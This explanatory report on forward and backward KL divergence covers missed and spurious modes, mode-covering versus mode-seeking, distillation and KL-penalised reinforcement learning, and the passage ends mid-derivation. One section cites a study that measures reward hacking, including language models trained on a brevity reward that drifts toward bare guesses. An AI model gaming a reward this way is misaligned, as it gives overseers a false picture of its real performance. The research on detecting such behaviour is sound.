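# Forward and Backward KL Divergence as Measures of Missed and Spurious Modes, and When to Use Jensen–Shannon Divergence

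## What does it mean to compare a model's outputs with real data?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951. People who build generative models (programs that learn from examples and then produce new text, images or other data) use it to check how closely the output resembles real data. Swapping the two distributions in the formula changes both the number and its meaning, and researchers call the two versions forward and backward KL. A related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both distributions with their average and gives the same number in either order.

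A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a share, and the shares add up to one. Suppose an online shop's customers write to a chat assistant. Half of the messages ask where a parcel is, 30% ask how to return something, 19% report that goods arrived damaged, and 1% ask for a tax invoice. Those four shares are a distribution. The shop wants to test a new assistant before customers use it, so it has a language model play the customer and write thousands of messages. These messages fall into the same four types, but their shares may differ from the real ones. Here are the real shares, called P, next to those of two candidate models.

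| Type of request | Real data P | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where is my parcel? | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2. How do I return this? | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 3. My goods arrived damaged | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 4. I need a tax invoice | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Every single message from either model might look perfectly genuine. What is wrong with the models shows up only in the shares.

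A mode is a category or region where a distribution concentrates probability. Model A almost never produces damaged goods, which are a mode of the real data, so they are a missed mode. Model B often produces tax invoices, which are rare among real customers, so they are a spurious mode. *Boltzmann Encoded Adversarial Machines* (Fisher, Smith and Walsh, 2018) uses "spurious modes" in this sense and argues that a standard way of training certain neural networks tends to create them. Other researchers borrow the terms recall and precision from search engines. A model with low recall leaves out things that occur in the real data, and a model with low precision produces things that don't.

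Shares must add up to one, so a model that produces too little of one type must produce too much of another, and vice versa. Model A's share of damaged goods is 18 points too low, and those points go to parcels and returns, which were already common. Model B's share of tax invoices is 19 points too high, and those points come from the other three types, a small amount from each, so all three remain common.

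Real messages have to be sorted into types before their shares can be compared with a model's. Counting whole texts won't work, since they hardly ever repeat. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that the number of possible word sequences grows exponentially with their length, so even an enormous corpus contains a vanishing fraction of them. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, instead had a language model describe how the user behaved in each conversation, then sorted similar descriptions into clusters. Each cluster counts as one mode, and its share is the fraction of conversations in it. The choice of groups can change how large a gap appears. If the shop filed damaged goods under returns, the real share of the merged type would be 0.49 and model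 A's would be 0.39, so an obvious omission would look like a modest shortfall.

A model agrees with real data when its outputs are typical of that data, whether or not they are correct. High probability means typical, as Aboulalaâ puts it. If real customers write rude messages full of typos, a model that writes polite, flawless ones matches them poorly.

### Why it matters which failure occurred

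Suppose the new assistant mishandles half of all damaged-goods messages and handles everything else well. It would fail on 9.5% of real customers' messages but only 0.5% of model A's, so a shop that tested it on model A's messages would release it. If it instead mishandled half of the invoice requests, it would fail on 0.5% of real messages but 10% of model B's, so engineers who tested it on model B's messages would work on a problem that almost no customers have.

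The shop might also use the invented messages to train the assistant. Mehri and colleagues warn that both failures bias training as well as testing, and that the resulting assistants struggle with the variety of real users. If the shop can reliably sort messages by type, it can restore the real proportions by discarding some. It could keep about 7,890 of 10,000 messages from model B, but only 526 of 10,000 from model A, because just 100 of those are about damaged goods and they must make up 19% of what remains. To keep more of model A's messages, the shop would need new ones about damaged goods.

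Spurious modes can be a worse problem than missed ones. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, consider precision arguably more important when a model writes directly for readers, because one bad output can leave a lasting bad impression, whereas readers may not notice the sentences a model cannot write. This seems right for a chatbot or a translation system, but it does not apply to a simulator, whose purpose is to expose the assistant to whatever real users will do.

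### From shares to a single number

KL divergence is built from the log-ratio log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the distribution of the real data, Q is the model's distribution, and x is one possible outcome. The log-ratio is positive when x is more common in the real data than in the model's outputs, negative when it is less common, and zero when it is equally common in both. For damaged goods and model A, the ratio is 0.19/0.01 = 19, and its natural logarithm is 2.94.

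There is a good reason for the logarithm. Imagine receiving messages without knowing whether they come from real customers or from model A. One damaged-goods message is 19 times as likely to have come from the customers. Two independent ones are 19 × 19 = 361 times as likely. Ratios multiply as messages come in, and their logarithms simply add up, so the log-ratio works as a running score of evidence. The KL divergence is the average score per message:

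KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes, and each log-ratio counts in proportion to how often the outcome occurs in the real data. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. For model A the calculation goes like this:

| Type of request | P/A | ln(P/A) | P × ln(P/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 0.833 | −0.182 | −0.091 |
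| Return | 0.789 | −0.236 | −0.071 |
| Damaged goods | 19 | 2.944 | 0.559 |
| Tax invoice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.397 |

So KL(P‖A) is 0.397 nats, or 0.573 bits.

A model can't push the total below zero by over-producing things, even though two of the rows are negative. Adding the model's share to each row and subtracting the real share changes the rows to 0.009, 0.009, 0.379 and 0, but leaves the total the same because both sets of shares add up to one. Let r be the model's share divided by the real share. Since ln r never exceeds r − 1, and equals it only at r = 1, no corrected row can be negative, and a row is zero only when the two shares are equal. KL divergence is therefore never negative, and is zero only when the distributions are identical, a result known as Gibbs' inequality. *Information Theory for Expectation Measures* (Harremoës, 2025) includes the correction in the definition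 of KL divergence. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) uses it because, when the distributions almost agree, the uncorrected rows nearly cancel, and a computer's rounding errors can be larger than the small true answer.

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. All four types, including tax invoices, are in the support of the shop's data. Kumar and Sundaresan (2014), in *Minimization Problems Based on Relative α-Entropy II*, give the usual conventions for outcomes with probability zero. An outcome with probability zero under the first distribution adds nothing to the sum. An outcome that has a positive probability under the first distribution but probability zero under the second makes the whole sum infinite, so KL divergence has no upper limit. If model A never produced damaged-goods messages, instead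 of producing one in a hundred, KL(P‖A) would be infinite rather than 0.397.

KL divergence can also be understood in terms of surprise. The surprise of an outcome, −log P(x), is small for common outcomes and large for rare ones: 1 bit for a parcel question, 6.6 bits for an invoice request. Its average over the real data is the entropy of P, which measures how varied the data are and is 1.543 bits for the shop. If we compute surprise from the model's probabilities but still average over the real data, we get the cross-entropy, −Σ P(x) log Q(x), which is 2.116 bits for model A. The difference between the cross-entropy and the entropy is the KL divergence, 0.573 bits, as found above. It is also the average number of extra bits needed to store each message, over long runs, with a code designed for model A instead of one designed for the real shares.

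Most language models learn by lowering a cross-entropy. The entropy of the training data does not depend on the model, so lowering the cross-entropy on that data is the same as lowering the KL divergence with the data as the first argument, as Aboulalaâ works out in detail. But the two are not interchangeable as scores, because even a perfect model of the shop's customers would have a cross-entropy of 1.543 bits, and a shop with more varied customers would have a higher minimum. We therefore need the entropy of the data to tell how far the model, with its cross-entropy of 2.116, is from perfect.

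Finally, KL divergence is not symmetric. For a fair coin and one that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.51 nats when averaged over tosses of the fair coin and 0.37 nats when averaged over tosses of the biased coin. It is therefore not a distance in the mathematical sense, although many texts loosely call it one. Aboulalaâ complains that accounts of language-model training often speak of minimising a "distance" without saying in which direction.

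### Which direction is "forward"?

Here P always stands for the real data and Q for the model's outputs. Forward KL is KL(P‖Q), the average of log(P/Q) over real data, and backward KL is KL(Q‖P), the average of log(Q/P) over model outputs. Mehri and colleagues use the same letters and names, but many papers say "reverse" instead of "backward". Meister and colleagues call a measure forward when the reference distribution comes first and reverse when it comes second. Fuge's (2025) textbook chapter in *Measuring Distribution Distances* is consistent with this convention, with the target p as the reference and q as the model.

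Unfortunately, sources differ in which letter they use for the target distribution. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning, writes q for the target and p for the distribution that the algorithm learns, so its forward KL is KL(q‖p). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models from human judgements, uses P for the new model and Q for the older one it should stay close to, so its KL(P‖Q) is the reverse KL. Anyone who copies a formula from that book and reads the letters as they are used here will mix up missed and spurious modes.

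The reference distribution need not be real data either. *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (2023) studies methods for choosing text from a trained language model. The reference there is the language model itself, which is the first argument of the forward KL. A low forward KL means that the chosen text covers what the model would produce, but it doesn't show whether people write that way.

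Information theorists also use "forward" and "reverse" in almost the opposite way to machine-learning researchers. In Kumar and Sundaresan, a forward projection adjusts the first distribution in the divergence to minimise it, and a reverse projection adjusts the second. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a model to data, chooses the model under which the observed data are most probable. This adjusts the second distribution, so they call the result a reverse projection, while machine-learning researchers would say that the same procedure minimises the forward KL. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) uses two more names, moment projection for minimising the forward KL and information projection for minimising the reverse KL.

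It is safest to ignore the name a paper uses and look at the formula. KL divergence averages over the distribution written first. If that is the real data distribution, the divergence is forward KL as this report uses the term.

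## What does each direction of KL divergence penalise?

Forward KL averages over real data and backward KL averages over the model's outputs, so they weight the same discrepancy differently. A mode that makes up a share a of the real data and a share b of the model's outputs adds a·ln(a/b) to the forward KL and b·ln(b/a) to the backward KL. The two logarithms have the same size and opposite signs. Most of the difference between the two measures comes from the weight in front of the logarithm, which is a in the forward term and b in the backward term.

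Suppose the real share of damaged-goods messages stays at 0.19 while a model produces fewer and fewer of them:

| Model's share b | Forward term, a·ln(a/b) | Backward term, b·ln(b/a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.122 | −0.064 |
| 0.01 | 0.559 | −0.029 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | −0.005 |
| 0.000001 | 2.309 | −0.00001 |

The forward term grows without limit, by 0.19 × ln 10 = 0.44 nats each time b falls tenfold. The backward term dips slightly and then returns to zero, because it is weighted by how often the model produces the mode.

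If a goes to zero instead, the backward term grows without bound. Invoice requests make up 20% of model B's messages. With a real share of 1%, they add 0.60 to the backward KL. With a real share of one in a thousand they would add 1.06, and with one in a million 2.44. The forward term is −0.03 at a real share of 1% and goes to zero as the share falls.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, use this argument to explain why models trained in different ways fail differently. They conclude that forward KL penalises extremely heavily any failure to cover part of the data, but penalises fake-looking samples extremely lightly, and that backward KL does the reverse. This is true of the term for the faulty mode. But the modes' shares add up to one, so a fault in one mode also changes the terms for the others, and researchers report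 the total. Two extreme cases show the effect on the total.

### A model that only leaves things out

Let S be a part of the real data with total share s, and suppose that a model reproduces S perfectly and never produces anything else. Inside S, the model's probabilities are the real ones scaled up so that they add to one: Q(x) = P(x)/s. The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is therefore 1/s for every output the model can produce, and the average of its logarithm is

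KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/s) = −ln s.

The forward KL is infinite, because some real outcomes have probability zero under the model.

In the shop, a model that writes only parcel and return questions, in the right proportion of five to three, covers 80% of the real data and has a backward KL of −ln 0.8 = 0.223. A model that writes only parcel questions has a backward KL of 0.693. Neither value is very high for a model that ignores whole types of customer.

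*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on compressing slow video generators into fast ones, proves the same result for a reference distribution made of non-overlapping components, where the reference is the slow generator's output rather than real data. If the fast generator can copy only one component, its backward KL is lowest when it copies the largest. The paper adds that backward KL does not directly penalise the absence of the others. The score, −ln s, does rise as the model leaves out more, but it doesn't depend on what makes up the missing part. A model that covers half of the real data scores 0.693 whether the other half is one common request or five hundred rare ones.

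### A model that only adds junk

Now suppose that a model reproduces the real data perfectly in a fraction 1 − e of its outputs and produces junk in the remaining fraction e, where junk means something that never occurs in reality. For every real outcome, Q(x) = (1 − e)·P(x), so the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is always 1/(1 − e), and

KL(P‖Q) = −ln(1 − e).

This time the backward KL is infinite. The formula for the forward KL matches the previous one because P and Q have swapped roles. The real data are now the model's outputs restricted to a part with share 1 − e. When e is small, −ln(1 − e) is close to e, so 5% junk gives a forward KL of 0.051 nats. Slightly odd messages and random characters raise it by the same amount, provided real customers never write either.

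Most junk outputs have some nonzero probability under P, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) covers that case too. It compares a language model before and after further training, with the earlier version as P, to detect whether training has introduced new behaviour. If a fraction e of the later model's outputs come from the new behaviour, the model still gives every old output at least 1 − e times its old probability. The paper proves that the forward KL is therefore at most −ln(1 − e), whatever the new behaviour is. The backward KL has no such limit. If all the new outputs fall in a region that had probability q under P, and q is below e, the backward KL is at least e·ln(e/q) − e. For 5% new outputs, this lower bound is about 0.15 when q is one in a thousand and 0.49 when q is one in a million.

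They also ran a simulation in which the reference was a bell curve and the model put 5% of its outputs in a second bell curve six standard deviations away. The forward KL was 0.0505 and the backward KL was 0.704. Moving the second curve further out raised only the backward KL. They then tested the opposite fault, using a two-peaked reference and a model that kept only one peak. The forward KL was 8.31 and the backward KL was 0.689, close to the 0.693 that −ln s gives when the model covers half the data.

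### When 99% of the output is noise

Putting e = 0.99 into the junk formula gives −ln 0.01 = ln 100 = 4.61 nats, so a model whose outputs are 99% noise has a finite and possibly modest forward KL. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, make this point about log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to real data. They credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre. Take any good model p and any bad one q, such as white noise, and build a mixture that draws from p 1% of the time and from q 99% of the time. For every real image x,

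ln[0.01·p(x) + 0.99·q(x)] ≥ ln[0.01·p(x)] = ln p(x) − ln 100.

The mixture loses at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood per image, and its forward KL rises by at most the same amount.

For the shop's four types of request, 4.61 nats (ln 100) is a very poor score, more than eleven times model A's. With images or long texts, 4.61 nats can be negligible compared with the gaps between models. The log-likelihood of an image is roughly proportional to its number of pixels, so these gaps grow with image size, while ln 100 stays the same. Theis and colleagues note that the gaps can be in the thousands of nats even for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs.

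The same thing happens with text. Suppose a language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) slightly too little probability and loses 0.01 nats per token, or 5 nats over a 500-token message. Even if all of its messages are readable, its forward KL is worse than that of a model that writes noise 99% of the time and matches the true distribution the other 1%. The second model loses at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

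If q reproduces training images instead of generating noise, the mixture's samples look real 99% of the time, and the log-likelihood again falls by no more than 4.61. So in high dimensions, we can infer little about log-likelihood from how samples look, and vice versa.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the model is for. Someone who used the noisy mixture to compress images would use at most a trivial 6.64 extra bits per image. Theis and colleagues also show that it would do well at classifying images or filling in missing pixels, because the good component assigns so much more probability to a real image than the noise does that it determines the answer. But the mixture would be useless to a shop that wants simulated customers, and backward KL would show this, because 99% of the outputs it averages over almost never occur in reality.

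Forward KL's small penalty for spurious modes may also affect training. Fisher and colleagues argue that random error in training makes models with nearly equal forward KL indistinguishable, and that many more models have a low forward KL than have a low KL in both directions. Training can then reduce the forward KL while the backward KL rises.

### The scores of models A and B

Here are the terms for the shop's two candidate models, in nats. They are rounded, so a column can miss its total by 0.001.

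| Type of request | A, forward | A, backward | B, forward | B, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | −0.091 | 0.109 | 0.112 | −0.089 |
| Return | −0.071 | 0.090 | 0.055 | −0.046 |
| Damaged goods | 0.559 | −0.029 | 0.045 | −0.035 |
| Tax invoice | 0 | 0 | −0.030 | 0.599 |
| Total | 0.397 | 0.170 | 0.181 | 0.429 |

Model B is better by forward KL, which penalises model A heavily for omitting damaged goods, but model A is better by backward KL, which penalises model B heavily for the extra invoice requests.

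Model A's backward score is easier to understand as a cross-entropy minus an entropy. Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, uses this split to argue that backward KL is a reasonable idealisation of how people judge samples. He assumes that an output looks worse the more surprising it is under the real distribution. The average surprise over the model's outputs is the cross-entropy −Σ Q(x) ln P(x). A model could minimise this by always producing the most common outcome, so Huszár also rewards variety by subtracting the entropy of Q, which gives KL(Q‖P).

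Model A's cross-entropy is 0.936 nats, below the 1.069 average surprise of real messages, so its messages are more typical of real customers than the customers' own. Its backward KL is above zero only because its messages lack variety, with an entropy of 0.766. Meister and colleagues want a measure of precision alone, so they drop the entropy and mainly use the cross-entropy. That suits their purpose, but it ranks model A above a perfect simulator, and a model that writes only parcel questions, at 0.693, above both.

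### Why neither score is a pure detector

Forward KL rises with missing behaviour and backward KL with invented behaviour, but each also rises with the other fault, so neither measures the amount of one fault alone. Mehri and colleagues treat them roughly as separate measures, taking high forward KL as a sign of low recall and high backward KL as a sign of low precision.

Model B's forward KL is 0.181 although the model misses no request type. Its extra invoice requests reduce the shares of the other types, but even damaged goods, the most affected, keeps 79% of its correct share. We can measure this effect by adding b − a to each forward term and a − b to each backward term, the correction behind Gibbs' inequality. A mode that never occurs in reality (a = 0) then adds exactly b to the forward KL, and a mode that the model never produces (b = 0) adds exactly a to the backward KL. Each direction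 therefore penalises the fault it is supposed to ignore by about one nat per unit of misplaced probability. For the fault it is supposed to catch, it multiplies the misplaced probability by a logarithm that can grow without limit.

A model can also have a high forward KL without coming close to missing a mode. For example, a model that cuts parcel questions from 50% to 13% and raises the other three types in proportion has a forward KL of 0.397, the same as model A's. Yet 1,300 of every 10,000 messages would still be about parcels, which is plenty for testing an assistant, whereas model A produces 100 about damaged goods.

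Rare modes cause the opposite error. A model that writes invoice requests at one-hundredth of their true rate, and is otherwise accurate, has a forward KL of only 0.036. To reach model A's score by missing invoice requests alone, it would have to write only one in about 50 billion billion messages. The score is infinite if the model never writes them, but it rises so slowly as their share approaches zero that a 1% mode can be practically absent with little effect on the score. (In a finite sample the count would be zero, and researchers usually add a small amount to every count to avoid an infinite score.) If a rare request is important, such as a report that a product caught fire, the shop should check its share separately.

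A large gap between the forward and backward KL shows which kind of fault dominates, because once both terms have the correction, an under-produced mode always adds more to the forward KL and an over-produced mode always adds more to the backward KL. Nearly equal totals are ambiguous. They can come from severe faults of both kinds. If a model gets parcels and returns right but swaps the other two shares, producing 1% damaged goods and 19% invoices, both scores are 0.530. They can also come from many mild mismatches, because when a and b are close, both corrected terms are about (b − a)²/(2a). Most of the simulators that Mehri and colleagues tested have very close scores. GPT-5.4, for instance, has 0.261 forward and 0.265 backward on coding tasks, and we can't tell from these two numbers which explanation applies.

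Harmless differences can also hide a fault. Li and colleagues repeated their simulation after shifting the model's main bell curve by one standard deviation to represent a harmless change in style. The shift alone gave a KL divergence of 0.477 in both directions. Adding the 5% of invented outputs raised the forward KL to 0.528, an 11% increase that would be easy to overlook, and the backward KL to 1.161.

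Their experiments with language models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on one reward at a time and compared each copy with the original. One mathematics reward favoured correct answers and another favoured short answers, which in their main experiments pushes models towards bare guesses. The copy trained for brevity had a backward KL of 4.18 nats per token, against 1.01 for the copy trained for correctness. Its forward KL was lower, at 0.15 against 0.68. Part of this contrast may come from averaging per token, since a very short answer spreads its divergence over few tokens. On programming tasks, both forward and backward KL were higher for the copies trained for speed than for those trained for correctness.

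### Finding the mode at fault

The individual terms reveal more than the totals, but the uncorrected ones can mislead. In the table of scores, model A's only positive backward terms are for parcels and returns, and model B's largest forward term is for parcels. Anyone who looked for the biggest number would blame the wrong types. The corrected terms don't have this problem:

| Type of request | A, forward | A, backward | B, forward | B, backward |
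|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Return | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Damaged goods | 0.379 | 0.151 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Tax invoice | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.409 |
| Total | 0.397 | 0.170 | 0.181 | 0.429 |

After the correction, both directions show that model A's problem is damaged goods and model B's is invoices. They differ only in how severe each problem appears. The correction hides the sign, so one still needs the shares to tell whether the model produces too much or too little.

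When there are hundreds of modes, it can be easier to group them. Baumann, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Parity Supervision as a Driver of Generalization in Quantum Generative Modeling*, study models that generate bit strings short enough that every possible string can be listed, so they know each string's true probability and whether it is valid. They split the forward KL into parts. One is −ln of the share of outputs that are valid, which is the −ln(1 − e) of the junk formula. Another measures whether the model divides its valid outputs correctly between strings in the training data and strings outside it. The rest measures errors within each of those two groups.

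We can apply the same method to the shop by putting damaged goods in one group and the other three types in another. The split between the groups accounts for 0.3969 of model A's 0.3974 nats of forward KL. Model A gets the proportions among the other three types almost exactly right, so an engineer only has to make it write more about damaged goods.

Mehri and colleagues sort their clusters of user behaviour by the ratio of real to simulated conversations. They call a cluster well captured if the two are roughly balanced, missed if real users dominate, and hallucinated if simulated users dominate. The ratio shows whether a cluster is missed or hallucinated, which the corrected terms don't. But it doesn't depend on the cluster's size, so a cluster with 19 real conversations and one simulated one looks as bad as a cluster with 1,900 and 100, even though the corrected terms for the larger cluster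 would be 100 times as big.

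## Do "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" describe what trained models do?

The shop scored models A and B after they were finished, but engineers also use KL divergence to train models, adjusting a model to make its divergence from some target as low as they can. Many researchers call forward KL "mode-covering" and backward KL "mode-seeking" because of what happens when they minimise each one. The names suggest that a model trained on forward KL should cover every mode of the data, perhaps adding spurious ones, and that a model trained on backward KL should pick out some modes and miss the rest. If that held in general, the shop could guess which simulators miss modes from how their makers trained them.

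### One bell curve for two peaks

The standard example of mode-covering and mode-seeking uses one-dimensional data. Suppose the data distribution P is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), where N(m, v) is the Gaussian with mean m and variance v. Half the data then cluster around −3 and half around 3. The model Q must be a single Gaussian, so training can only choose its mean and variance.

The entropy of P is fixed, so minimising the forward KL means minimising the cross-entropy, which for a bell curve is

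½ ln(2πv) + (average of (x − m)² over the real data) / (2v).

The average is smallest when m is the mean of the data, which is 0. It then equals the variance of the data, which is 10 (1 from the spread within each peak plus 9 from the squared distance of each peak from the centre). The whole expression is smallest when v is also 10, so the best fit is N(0, 10).

Backward KL gives no such neat formula here, but a numerical search ends almost exactly on one of the peaks, at N(3, 1) or N(−3, 1), depending on where it starts. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes these as two local minima, meaning that no small change to the curve lowers the score. These are the scores of both fits, in nats:

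| Model | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10), stretched over both peaks | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(3, 1), on one peak | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Each curve scores better than the other on the measure used to fit it. The wide curve puts 25% of its outputs between −1 and 1, where only 2% of the real data lie. The narrow curve produces realistic values but misses half of the data.

Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005) gives a general account of a family of divergences that includes both directions of KL. He calls backward KL "zero-forcing" because the model must give zero probability to anything that has zero probability in the data. He adopts the terms "inclusive" for forward KL and "exclusive" for backward KL from Frey and colleagues. When the peaks are unequal, backward KL favours the one with the most total probability, even if another is taller.

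These results don't depend on bell curves. Minka also fits two yes-or-no variables that always agree with a model that treats them as independent. Suppose a quarter of the shop's customers open and close their messages in Spanish, the others do both in English, and the model has to choose the opening and closing languages independently. Minimising forward KL gets each share right, so a quarter of openings and a quarter of closings are Spanish, but three-eighths of the messages mix the languages, which no real customer does. Minimising backward KL gives a model that produces only English messages.

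In both examples, the model cannot match the data, because a single bell curve has only one peak and independent choices of language can disagree. When Theis and colleagues fitted one bell curve to a mixture, minimizing forward KL put a lot of probability where there were no data, while minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence fitted the curve to one mode. Theis and colleagues stress that all these objectives lead to the same result if the model can represent the data exactly and there are enough data. Huszár likewise says that the two directions of KL differ only in the errors they produce when the model is too simple.

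### What happens when the model is flexible enough?

If Q could be a mixture of two bell curves, minimising either forward or backward KL would give P itself, because each is zero only when Q matches P exactly. Minimising either one would also recover the shop's real shares if the model could set all four independently.

In *Variational f-divergence Minimization*, Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on seven clusters of points arranged in a circle, using an approximation to backward KL, and it reproduced all seven. But they had to blur the data heavily at first and sharpen it gradually, so that training could account for clusters far from the network's current outputs. On handwritten digits, they began with forward KL to avoid a poor solution such as a collapse onto a few modes. Even a model flexible enough to match the data may therefore get stuck in a poor solution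 during training.

Adversarial networks show that the training procedure can matter more than the divergence. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. These networks are known for mode collapse, in which the generator produces sharp images of only a few kinds. The original method approximately minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but when researchers trained such networks on forward KL instead, the samples were still sharp and still came from few modes. This is evidence against the explanation many people had accepted, that the Jensen–Shannon divergence caused both the sharpness and the missing modes. The networks also leave out modes that they have the capacity to represent. Backward KL does not favour this, because the score −ln s falls as a model covers more of the data.

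This evidence is not conclusive about the divergences themselves. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the adversarial method trains the discriminator to maximize a lower bound on the divergence and the generator to minimize that bound. A network trained "on forward KL" in this way may never reach a low forward KL. Still, it would have been wrong to predict from the name alone that the network would cover all the modes.

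### Training on data

Most language models are first trained to predict the next token of a large body of text. This maximum-likelihood training minimises forward KL, so if the label "mode-covering" is accurate, these models should spread their probability too widely rather than too narrowly. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove a precise version of this in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*. They show that once training has converged, the model's average entropy equals the average entropy of its target plus the remaining forward KL.

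For example, suppose a large model greets new customers with "Hello" or "Welcome", equally often, and returning customers with "Hello" or "Thanks", equally often. A smaller model learns to imitate it but cannot tell the two groups apart, so it must use the same probabilities for both. Minimising forward KL gives it the average of the two distributions, which is "Hello" 50%, "Welcome" 25% and "Thanks" 25%. The large model's entropy is 1 bit, the remaining forward KL is 0.5 bits and the small model's entropy is 1.5 bits. The small model sometimes thanks new customers, which the large model never does. Minimising backward KL gives a model that always writes "Hello", with an entropy of zero, because the large model never uses "Welcome" for returning customers or "Thanks" for new ones, and giving either greeting any probability would make the backward KL infinite.

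The true entropy of text is unknown, but adding it to the forward KL gives the cross-entropy, so the theorem predicts that a converged model's average entropy equals its loss on its training data. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2, a family of open language models whose training data are public, and found that the two closely match at every model size. They conclude that pretrained models err by assigning probability to text outside the data, not by being overconfident.

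That supports the name "mode-covering" on average, but a model could still miss a rare mode, such as invoice requests, because doing so barely raises the forward KL.

Forward KL also covers only the data used for training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a model that already has an old mode and is trained further on examples of a new one. Suppose the modes don't overlap, the model reproduces each perfectly, and it gives the old mode a share β of its probability. Its forward KL on the new data is −ln(1 − β), the same formula as for junk, because the old mode never occurs in the new data. This is lowest at β = 0, so training on forward KL removes the old mode completely. Backward KL to a target containing both modes keeps the old one at its proper share, which is the opposite of what the names "mode-covering"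 and "mode-seeking" suggest.

Mixing old examples into the training data solves the problem. If they make up a fraction λ of the data, the best value of β is λ. If the shop fine-tunes a simulator on only one month of messages, the simulator may lose types of request that were absent that month, whatever people call its training objective.

### Training one model to imitate another

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher), which takes the place of P. Engineers can choose the direction of KL here because they can look up the teacher's probability for any token. Some have preferred backward KL because they think a small student should concentrate on the teacher's main modes.

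Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue that neither name applies, because a language model's next-token distribution can have any number of peaks. A language model gives each possible token a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes the raw score of token x up or down by an amount that depends on the objective:

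Forward KL: P(x) − Q(x)

Backward KL: Q(x) × [ln(P(x)/Q(x)) + KL(Q‖P)]

Training stops when the gradient is zero. For forward KL, this happens only when P and Q are equal. For backward KL, P(x)/Q(x) must be the same for every token, and since both sets of probabilities add up to one, the ratio must be 1. So both objectives have the same solution, and in toy experiments both students had matched the teacher after 200 passes through the data.

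During training, though, the two losses push the student very differently. If we treat the shop's four types of request as tokens, forward KL pushes up model A's score for damaged goods by 0.18, and backward KL by only 0.03. If model A's share of damaged goods were closer to zero, the forward push would approach 0.19 and the backward push would almost vanish, because it is multiplied by Q(x). Model B overestimates invoice requests, and backward KL pushes their score down by 0.51, compared with 0.19 for forward KL. This matches *ToDi*, in which Jung, Yoon and colleagues report that forward KL raises tokens the student underestimates and backward KL suppresses those it overestimates. So a mode that the student has almost lost can stay missing for a long time under backward KL, even though the best possible student has it.

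In practice, distillation runs are short, often 10 or 20 passes over the data, and students are too small to copy their teachers. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues distilled a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 120 million and used Rouge-L, a word-overlap score, to measure how closely the models' answers matched reference answers. On their largest test set, the teacher scored 31.6, the forward-KL student 19.3 and the backward-KL student 19.4. The two students scored nearly the same, but both were far from matching the teacher, as they would at the optimum in the proof. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that the equivalence claim assumes a capable enough student and exact optimisation, neither of which is common in practice. Rouge-L also can't show which modes are missing, since a student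 can score well by writing one typical answer to each question.

Entropy is closer to what the shop cares about. Zucchet and Linderman distilled each of three larger Qwen3 models into a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. In every case, forward KL raised the student's entropy and backward KL lowered it. Whether the training texts came from the student or the teacher had an effect two to three times smaller. But in their toy model, backward KL raised the student's entropy above the teacher's when the task was hard enough, so backward KL does not always narrow the output.

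Losing variety during distillation can hurt a model in later training. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), students trained with backward KL solved more mathematics problems immediately after distillation than those trained with forward KL. The students then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces the successful ones. With one teacher, the backward-KL student fell from about 45% correct to 36%, while the forward-KL student rose from about 40% to 45%. The paper attributes this to the backward-KL student's lower entropy, which left it fewer alternatives to explore.

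### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a high reward R(y), a number that might come from a program that checks answers or from a model of human preferences. To keep the model from drifting too far, engineers usually subtract a penalty for differing from the starting model Q₀:

J(Q) = Σ Q(y)R(y) − β·KL(Q‖Q₀)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To see what the best model looks like, define a target G by tilting the starting model towards high rewards, with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one:

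G(y) = Q₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the backward KL gives

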